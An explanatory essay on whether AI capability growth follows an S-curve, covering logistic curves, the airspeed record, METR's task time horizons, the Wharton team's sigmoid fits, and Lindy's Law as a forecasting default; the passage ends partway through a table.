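# Whether AI progress follows an S-curve, and why general-purpose AI is hard to forecast as one technology

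## What an S-curve is and how it is applied to technology

An S-curve, or sigmoid, is a line on a graph that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again until it is nearly flat. Biologists draw it for populations that outgrow their food supply, epidemiologists for the total number of cases in an outbreak, and historians of technology for engines, aircraft and telephones. People disagree about whether artificial intelligence is on such a curve and, if so, how far along it is. Most of the disagreement is about general-purpose AI. Unlike a chess program or a spam filter, a general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents can.

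### The logistic curve

When people write an S-curve down as a formula, they usually choose the logistic curve:

f(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

Here t is time, f(t) is the quantity that grows, and K is the ceiling at which the curve flattens. The rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs. The midpoint m is the time when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. On a logistic curve, this is also the inflection point, when growth per unit of time is greatest.

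The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced the curve in 1838 as a model of population. He had read Thomas Malthus, whose populations multiply without limit, and he added a ceiling. In Verhulst's model, the growth at any moment equals r · f · (1 − f/K), where f is the population and K is the ceiling, so growth depends on both the current population and the room left below the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the term in brackets is close to 1, and the population grows at almost the full rate r. The percentage growth rate falls to half of r at half the ceiling and to a tenth of r at nine tenths of the ceiling.

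The left end of the curve is therefore nearly exponential. Long before the midpoint, exp(−r(t − m)) is so large that adding 1 makes no practical difference. Without the 1, the formula becomes K · exp(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/r. The table compares the two formulas for a ceiling of 100, a midpoint in year 10 and an initial doubling time of one year.

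| Year | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 12 | 80 | 400 |
| 15 | 97 | 3,200 |

The curves differ by about 3% in year 5, which ordinary measurement error could hide, and by a factor of 33 in year 15, so early data are a poor guide to the ceiling. Some S-curves are also not logistic. The Gompertz curve, another common choice, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling, so a forecaster who finds the point of fastest growth still needs to know which curve applies to work out how much growth is left.

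### Performance, adoption and test scores

People use the name "S-curve" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

An S-curve can describe the performance of a single technology as effort goes into it. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explained the shape by breakthroughs and barriers. A breakthrough opens a new area of research. Returns to research there rise at first, because newcomers build up a common stock of knowledge, and then fall as the best ideas are used up. Progress slows until the technology meets its next barrier. Ayres's best figures come from oil refining. The Burton process of 1913, which used heat and pressure to break heavy oil into gasoline, cost $92,000 to develop. The processes that followed in 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and they improved performance over their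 predecessors by 22%, 35% and 25%. Performance stopped improving after 1942.

The horizontal axis in that account is effort. If spending grows fast enough, a technology can keep improving steadily over time even as each step costs more than the last. A cut in spending can also flatten the curve of progress plotted against time, even when plenty of good ideas remain.

The adoption curve plots the share of people or firms using a technology against time. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who made the idea famous, sorted adopters into innovators (2.5% of the total), early adopters (13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). The running total forms an S-curve as it rises from 2.5% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 100%. The process resembles an epidemic, in which each case leads to more cases until few people remain to infect. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten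 blog post about AI forecasts, uses epidemics as the standard case of a sigmoid, or S-curve. An adoption curve has an obvious upper limit because adoption cannot exceed 100%. It is also a poor sign of how good a technology is, since a product can keep spreading for decades after its makers have stopped improving it.

The third kind of S-curve appears in test scores, which level off because no score can exceed 100%. Suppose that a system's ability rises in a straight line, and that its chance of answering a question correctly is a logistic function of the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty. (Psychologists use this assumption, called the Rasch model, to score human exams.) If the test's questions are all of similar difficulty, the score stays near zero, rises quickly and then flattens just below 100%, even though ability keeps rising at the same rate. The last stage is called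 saturation, when the best systems solve nearly all the tasks and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

### One S-curve after another: the airspeed record

When a technology levels off, another may replace it, so a long rise can consist of several shorter ones. Astral Codex Ten uses the record for the fastest aircraft as an example, describing three or four generations of engine that each improved, neared a limit and gave way to something better. The dates and speeds below are official records.

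| Date | Aircraft | Propulsion | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston engine and propeller | 41 |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston engine and propeller | 204 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| August 1955 | North American F-100C | Jet | 1,323 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
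| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

Propeller aircraft became 18 times faster in the 33 years to 1939, but their top speed has barely increased since. The fastest piston-engined aircraft in level flight, a modified P-51 Mustang, reached 855 km/h in 2017, 13% faster than the 1939 record. Shock waves form on a propeller near the speed of sound, and more engine power does little to overcome them. Jet speeds followed a separate S-curve. The jet record rose by 36% in its first decade, grew to two and a half times its previous level in the next, and rose by 6% in the eleven years after that.

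The speed of sound was also a barrier for jets, but of a different kind. Ayres recalls that engineers expected speed to rise more or less smoothly with engine power, then found that turbulence near Mach 1 sharply raised the power required. Jets still exceeded that speed, but Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its slower rivals.

The speed record in the last row of the table has stood for fifty years. Eldon Joersz and George Morgan set it in an SR-71 on 28 July 1976, averaging 3,529.56 km/h over two runs of a 25-kilometre course, according to *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), a press release from FAI, the federation that certifies aviation records. The Astral Codex Ten post attributes the plateau partly to ramjets, engines that rely on forward speed to compress their air, reaching their limit at about 3,500 km/h. The post has the engine type wrong. The National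 Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Pratt & Whitney J58 Turbojet* classes the SR-71's engine as a turbojet, which has a mechanical compressor. The same engine powered the previous record holder, the YF-12A.

Physics does not limit aircraft to 3,500 km/h either. NASA's uncrewed X-43A, which also burned oxygen from the air, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004, and the rocket-powered X-15 had carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967. Neither counts toward the record, which covers only crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. The post's other explanation, that nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step, fits the facts better. A ceiling can be economic, and where it appears to be depends on what counts toward the record.

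Forecasters call the line that runs along the top of a series of S-curves an envelope curve. Its shape depends more on how often new technologies arrive and how far each one raises the ceiling than on the shape of any single S-curve. If a new technology arrives every ten years and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, the envelope grows tenfold per decade as long as this continues, however sharply each technology flattens. The envelope's growth slows when successors arrive late or raise the ceiling by less. Evidence that one technology is nearing its limit therefore does not show whether the longer rise is ending, and people near a barrier can misjudge it. In 1987 Ayres wrote that progress in chess computers had slowed and that nobody was still predicting when they would match the best human players. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

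### The terms used for AI systems

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and training means adjusting them repeatedly until the model does better at its task. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Parameter count and training compute both describe what developers put into a model, so they belong on the effort axis.

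A base model is trained on one task, predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. A reasoning model is a base model trained further to work through problems step by step before it answers. Developers often reward it for reaching answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and allowed to take many actions in a row.

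The resulting capability is harder to quantify. A capability curve plots what the best AI systems can do against time, which requires choosing a measure for the vertical axis. The usual choice is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, so scores cannot exceed 100%. Two other measures, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, are defined without a maximum.

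The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. "Length" means how long the task takes a human expert; the AI's own working time does not enter into it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation group METR updates as it tests new models, sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time, and it estimates the rest.
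2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR records its successes and failures.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to those results, with the human time on the horizontal axis and the agent's probability of success on the vertical. The curve slopes downward, since agents fail more often on longer tasks.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Reading the same curve at 80% gives a shorter horizon at higher reliability.

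A system with a two-hour horizon may solve some two-hour tasks every time and others never. METR found that, among tasks close to its horizon, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The work within a task must also be connected, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

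The logistic curve in METR's procedure runs across task lengths for one system at one moment. It is easily confused with the curve in the argument about AI progress, but it would look the same whether progress from year to year were slowing, steady or accelerating. Seeing a trend requires plotting the horizons of successive systems against their release dates.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for every benchmark and a capability for every model, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. This puts models that never took the same tests on one scale, which remains useful after any one benchmark saturates. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius, so models can be compared by the difference between their scores but not by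 the ratio.

### Four views of what comes next

Some people think AI progress is already slowing. They expect gains to shrink each year and the time horizon to take longer to double each time. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team from the Wharton School forecast this kind of slowdown in early 2026 after fitting several curves to METR's data.

The post argues that the trend will probably continue. People who take this position usually grant that growth must stop eventually, but they deny that anyone has shown the stop is near. For the next few years, they predict a doubling time similar to the recent one.

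Others think progress is speeding up. They expect doubling times to get shorter, especially if AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart these predictions are. If a time horizon first doubles in six months and the doubling time stays fixed, the horizon grows 64-fold in three years. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it grows about 30-fold, and if each takes 10% less time than the one before, about 400-fold. After one year, the three growth factors would be 4.0, 3.8 and 4.3.

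The remaining view is that AI progress can't be plotted on a single curve, because "AI" names a category of technologies, as "aviation" does. Airspeed stopped rising in 1976 while airliners went on getting safer and cheaper to fly, so whether aviation levelled off that year depends on what is measured. People who see AI this way expect that over the next few years some abilities will level off, others will keep improving or start to improve, and adoption will move at a different pace in each industry. They also expect a bend in one measure to be weak evidence about the rest.

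## The view that AI progress is already levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by a team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, makes the most detailed case that AI progress is already levelling off. It fits an S-curve to METR's data on the time horizons of leading models and finds that the curve's inflection point has already passed. Astral Codex Ten put the team's forecast first in a list of S-curves that people had announced too early.

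The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It makes the same claims and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The aim of both versions is "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", which is more modest than that title suggests.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

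METR's original study in March 2025 found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons explained 98% of their variation. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, and reported that a sigmoid's inflection point would lie far in the future.

Ge and colleagues repeated the exercise with data that ran to November 2025. They used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and this formula:

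h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is a model's 50% time horizon and d is its release date. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) has a ceiling of 1, so γ is the ceiling on the horizon. The other two parameters set the steepness and the midpoint. Ge and colleagues chose all three to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and METR's figures. The best fit has an inflection point on 6 June 2025.

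If the inflection point came in early June 2025, the time horizon could double at most once more, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, collects METR's figures, which allow a rough estimate of that ceiling. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July. This suggests a horizon of about 100 minutes in early June, and so a ceiling of about 200 minutes. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes in August. With a seven-month doubling time, the trend would have passed 200 minutes before the end of the year.

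### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

To explain the bend, Ge and colleagues also proposed that base models first improved exponentially as developers used more data and larger models, until scaling became too expensive. In their account, rapid gains in reasoning then took over after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Progress that looks like one exponential would then be two S-curves, with the second climbing as the first flattened.

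Their formula for this has two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Base ability, b, and reasoning ability, r, are each a sigmoid function of the release date. For a model without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because reasoning needs a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do.

They fitted this formula to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, choosing the parameters that made those results most probable. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, and the one for reasoning ability on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper's date. Under this fit, neither factor could double again after the second date, so the time horizon would grow less than fourfold in total from then on.

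Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces) in place of the two sigmoids. The table gives each curve's error. The last column is the square root of that error, with horizons measured in minutes, and indicates the size of a typical miss.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
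| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are weak evidence. They measured every error on the same models they had used to fit the curves, and they say the comparison is unfair because they fitted the curves by different criteria. The two-part model also has more parameters than METR's. Nobody has validated the assumption that abilities multiply, and a finer breakdown would include data, training methods and model design. They consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their forecast of a plateau assumes no further breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave others to judge whether one is likely.

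### Multiplying S-curves

The paper's Theorem 3.1 describes what happens when several sigmoids multiply. It takes k of them, equally steep, with inflection points at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Before time 0, f grows almost exactly as exp(kx), which is exponential growth at rate k. Between the first and last inflection points it roughly follows exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which still rises but by a shrinking percentage. After the last inflection point, f lies between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1. (One step of the printed proof is wrong, since it requires σ(2), which is 0.88, to be at least 0.93. A slightly different bound repairs it, and the theorem holds.)

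Verhulst's equation gives a simpler way to see the result. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is r(1 − f/K), and when quantities multiply, their growth rates add. For the product above, the growth rate is therefore:

[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Each bracket is close to 1 well before that component's inflection point, exactly 1/2 at that point, and close to 0 well after it. The growth rate of the whole is roughly the number of components that have not yet saturated.

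In this example, three components, A, B and C, have inflection points in years 5, 10 and 15. Each would double every 8.3 months on its own in its early phase. The table shows how much each adds to the yearly growth rate.

| Year | A | B | C | Total | Doubling time of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 2.8 months |
| 7.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.2 months |
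| 12.5 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 8.3 months |
| 17.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 9 years |

The product of the sigmoids slows long before the last one saturates. Its doubling time triples between year 0 and year 12.5. The doubling time can never shorten, whatever the spacing or mix of steep and shallow sigmoids, because every bracket in the sum only falls.

METR's data show progress speeding up rather than levelling off. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's revised estimates, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023.

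The theorem cannot reproduce this because, in it, every component grows at full speed from the start. In year 0 of the example, component C is 15 years from its inflection point but already adds as much to growth as A does. If AI worked this way, reasoning training would have been speeding up progress in 2019, five years before the first reasoning model, and inventions that nobody has made yet would be speeding up progress today.

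Some inventions have precursors. Researchers were prompting models to write out their reasoning in 2022, before anyone released a model trained specifically to do it. But counting that earlier work only moves the start of the slope back by about two years, and it doesn't help forecast inventions that don't exist yet.

The fitted two-part model largely avoids the problem because its bracket includes a 1. While reasoning is absent or weak, the bracket stays close to 1 and adds almost nothing to growth. The theorem leaves the 1 out, and putting it back changes the conclusion. Suppose an invention eventually multiplies capability by 100, through the factor 1 + 99 · σ(x − m), where m is its inflection point. Its contribution to growth starts near zero, peaks at 0.82 per year a little over two years before the inflection point, and then falls back to zero. If an invention like this arrives every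 five years, capability doubles every nine months on average for as long as they keep arriving.

The theorem, then, describes a fixed stock of inventions running out. It offers no evidence about whether AI developers are running out of them.

### How much the fits can show

The simple sigmoid's error is low in large part because it is measured as squared error in minutes. METR puts GPT-2's time horizon at about two seconds. A curve that put it at 200 seconds, a hundred times too long, would add 11 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes by four minutes would add 16. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally at two seconds and at two hours.

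The early models therefore barely affect the fitted sigmoid. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and a midpoint in June 2025, steep enough to match the later results, gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, while METR measured about five minutes. Giving recent models more weight is reasonable, since a bend in 2025 could only appear in their results, and METR's method has the opposite fault that GPT-2's result affects the slope for 2026. But the evidence for a bend then comes from about eight models released over 14 months.

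Comparing how well the two curves fit the same data also favours the sigmoid. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling can closely match an exponential, so the best logistic curve never fits worse than the best exponential by the same error measure, even if the true trend is exponential. A fairer test would hold some data back and compare how well each curve predicts them, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does with four other measures of capability.

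The two-part exponential model becomes a simple exponential when γ₂ is set to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. Yet its error in the table is more than eight times as large. That gap must come from how Ge and colleagues fitted the model. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects fitting methods, and the sigmoid's lower error is weaker evidence against the exponentials than it appears.

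METR rejects logistic fits altogether because early data are such a poor guide to the ceiling. METR's analysis of data up to March 2025 put the inflection point in the distant future, while the Wharton team's analysis of data up to November 2025 put it in the recent past, although the two teams may also have fitted their curves differently.

Separate evidence suggests that base ability has not plateaued. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the length of task that models can complete without writing out any reasoning, and found that it has doubled roughly every year. This is an imperfect measure of base ability, because developers now give models a good deal of training after the base stage. The growth does not fit a plateau, but it is much slower than in METR's main series, which fits the idea that reasoning has driven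 the recent gains.

### The models released afterwards

The paper's 15 models do not include two for which METR had already published results. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, five days before the paper's date.

The table compares METR's estimates for three later models with the two forecasts. The seven-month trend starts from GPT-5's result in August 2025. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours, so the last two rows use a proportionally higher ceiling for the sigmoid.

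| Model | Task set | METR's estimate | Seven-month trend | Estimated ceiling of the simple sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Original | 4.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Revised | 6 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Revised | 12 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.4 hours |

All three models are above the ceiling. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the figure for Opus 4.5. It also reported that the model's horizon at 80% reliability was only 27 minutes, barely longer than GPT-5's 25. That result favoured the Wharton team, but the stall was brief. METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, on the revised tasks, was about an hour.

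These measurements are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) also reports that it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the other 26 take.

Even so, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above the sigmoid's ceiling. Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the gap. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would also move the ceiling, because Ge and colleagues derived it from the same sort of data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

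The simple sigmoid has failed, but the exponential based on METR's original seven-month doubling time also did badly. It forecast 5.4 hours for February 2026, which is just inside METR's interval but less than half the central estimate of 12 hours. Both forecasts were too low, and they were much closer to each other than to 12 hours.

The two-part model is harder to judge. Ge and colleagues found that its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so results from early 2026 cannot distinguish between them. METR's series ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview, when METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. There are therefore no comparable measurements from the period that would have tested the model's predicted plateau. METR's later publications give that prediction little support. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities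 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported rapid improvement in the capabilities most relevant to AI research.

A defender of the levelling-off view could still question whether every doubling of the time horizon reflects the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task is for AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress on METR's chart in 2023 and 2024, when horizons rose from about 4 minutes to 40, may have looked faster than it was. But each doubling beyond 30 minutes required a larger gain in ability, which makes the later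 results more impressive. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

### Inputs, bounded tests and everyday work

Another argument for levelling off is that the steady trend in capability has depended on exponentially growing inputs, and will slow when developers can no longer increase them so quickly. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the training compute of leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. At that pace, compute grew about 2.4-fold in the seven months that the time horizon took to double.

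How much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly depends on how much of that progress comes from compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, time horizons would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. The slowdown would probably be worse, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. This is a good reason to expect slower progress once inputs grow more slowly, but it doesn't show that progress has already slowed.

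A weaker argument relies on test scores. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises the management professor Ethan Mollick for drawing exponential curves through four benchmarks scored from 0 to 100%. The curve for GDPval, which compares AI systems with human experts on professional tasks, doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% in April 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, scores had risen from about 12% to 94%, and the eight newest models all fell below the exponential curve. The post concludes that a logistic curve would fit the data better.

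The criticism of Mollick's curves is fair, but the conclusion about AI does not follow, since saturation alone would flatten these scores.

The post's point about cost is stronger. Some of the improvement may come from spending more on each answer. On a set of logic puzzles, the leading model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt, compared with $0.83 for the much weaker o1. But spending can't explain all of the improvement, because Gemini 3 Pro did far better than o1 and cost only about 50% more.

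In the most recent challenge, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared results from OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work with an extrapolation of METR's chart. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam's central estimate was about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes from Google's. He also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

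Naam's comparison is a serious objection to using benchmark results to judge everyday research, where tasks are messier and success is harder to define. It is weaker evidence of a plateau, because slow growth from a low level can continue for a long time. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

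## The view that the trend should be expected to continue

People who expect the trend to continue put the burden of proof on those who expect it to level off soon, because knowing that every exponential eventually ends isn't enough to predict when this one will. They cite seven years of data with no visible slowdown, and experts in other fields who predicted slowdowns too early.

### METR's record since 2019

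METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR has continued to add models to the series. The table uses Lee's rounded figures, plus METR's estimate for GPT-2. The last column shows the average doubling time since the model in the row above.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
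| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | 9.5 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The horizon doubled more than 14 times in seven years, and the last two intervals have the shortest doubling times. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of METR's range. The model completed some tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

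In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228, METR found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth is still exponential on work that a computer can check, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

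The exact pace depends on which tasks METR uses. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. But on both sets, growth has been faster since 2023 than over the whole period, and faster still since 2024.

Even forecasters who trusted the trend have guessed too low. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, revises a forecast its author made on 14 January 2026, before joining METR. The median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and the author's guess for the end of the year rose to more than 100 hours.

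The 12-hour figure is uncertain. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR first published a figure of 14.5 hours before correcting a statistical mistake in March. The results behind the estimate are harder to dismiss. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours.

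METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to the series. A ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, and METR has seen no evidence of growth slowing. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a logistic curve slows very little at first. When the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still nine tenths of the initial rate. A doubling time that started at 131 days would have lengthened to about 146, well within METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, yet the inflection point would be only 14 months away. METR's data therefore fit an inflection point next year about as well as one in ten years.

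### Bends that forecasters announced too early

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used this uncertainty to argue against people who predict a bend. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he agreed that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" but argued that the change need not come when someone happens to be analysing the data. His examples of bends predicted too early include the Wharton team's forecast, official forecasts of solar power and the United Nations' projections of birth rates.

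Alexander describes countries where birth rates kept falling at a steady pace while the UN kept predicting that the decline would slow. South Korea fits this pattern. Its fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. In the mid-2010s, the UN had projected a slow rise from about 1.3. The decline ended in 2024 with a small rise to 0.75, still far below the UN's projection.

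The UN's demographers based their forecast that South Korea's fertility would stop falling on a model drawn from the experience of many countries. In the model, fertility falls along a curve built from two logistic functions and later recovers part of the loss, as it had in several European countries. The forecast was reasoned but still failed, which suggests that having a theory is not enough to predict a bend in a trend reliably.

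The UN has also made the opposite mistake. In 2002 it projected a world population of 8.9 billion in 2050, and by 2012 it had raised the projection to 9.6 billion, partly because fertility in parts of Africa had fallen less than it expected. Anyone who relied on the decline continuing there would have been wrong.

The solar forecasts come from the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. (Alexander expands the initials WEO as "World Energy Organization", a body that does not exist.) The record is as bad as he suggests. In the 2010 edition's main scenario, the world reached about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, but it reached that level around the start of 2015. In the agency's defence, it presents these scenarios as the consequences of policies that governments have already announced, and governments kept adding new ones. But the agency kept projecting nearly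 flat annual installations long after the assumption of no new policies had proved a poor guide.

Alexander exaggerates when he writes that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Annual installations barely rose in 2012 and 2018, then jumped by more than 70% in 2023. An analyst who concluded in either flat year that growth was levelling off would have been wrong, despite having better evidence for that conclusion than there has been so far in METR's series.

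These cases show that experts can repeatedly predict a slowdown too early. They do not show how often such predictions are wrong, because Alexander chose cases in which they were. His essay also includes a case where it would have been wrong to expect the trend to continue, as the airspeed record has not been broken in the fifty years since 1976.

### Lindy's Law as a default

Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it, as an epidemiologist does with rates of infection and recovery. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will, on average, continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

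He explains it with a geyser. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads a sign saying that this one last erupted ten minutes ago. The visitor has arrived at a random point between two eruptions, so the share of the wait that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Call the time since the last eruption T. The next eruption comes within a further time s only if that share is greater than T/(T + s), and the chance of this is:

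1 − T/(T + s) = s/(T + s)

With T at ten minutes and s at sixty, the visitor has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of seeing an eruption within the hour. If the sign read 100,000 years instead, the chance would be about one in a billion.

A Pareto distribution with exponent 1 gives the same formula. In this distribution, the chance that a trend lasts longer than x years is proportional to 1/x. If the trend has already lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is 1/(T + s) divided by 1/T, which is T/(T + s). Alexander counts seven years of AI scaling, from 2019 to 2026. The chance that the trend ends within another two years is then 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%.

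His phrase "on average" could refer to the median or the mean, which differ here. The median remaining life is the time s at which the chance that the trend has ended, s/(T + s), reaches one half. This happens when s equals T, or seven years. The mean is the chance of survival, T/(T + s), integrated over all future time. The integral up to time s is T · ln(1 + s/T), which grows without limit, so the mean is infinite because a few trends last an extremely long time.

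In the version of the rule where the mean remaining life equals T, the exponent must be 2. The chance of the trend ending within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining life is under three years. Alexander uses "on average" and "median" for the same quantity, but his 22% is correct only if that quantity is the median.

The start date matters even more than the exponent. Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and other dates are just as easy to defend.

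| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, start of the fast growth in training compute | 16 | 11% |
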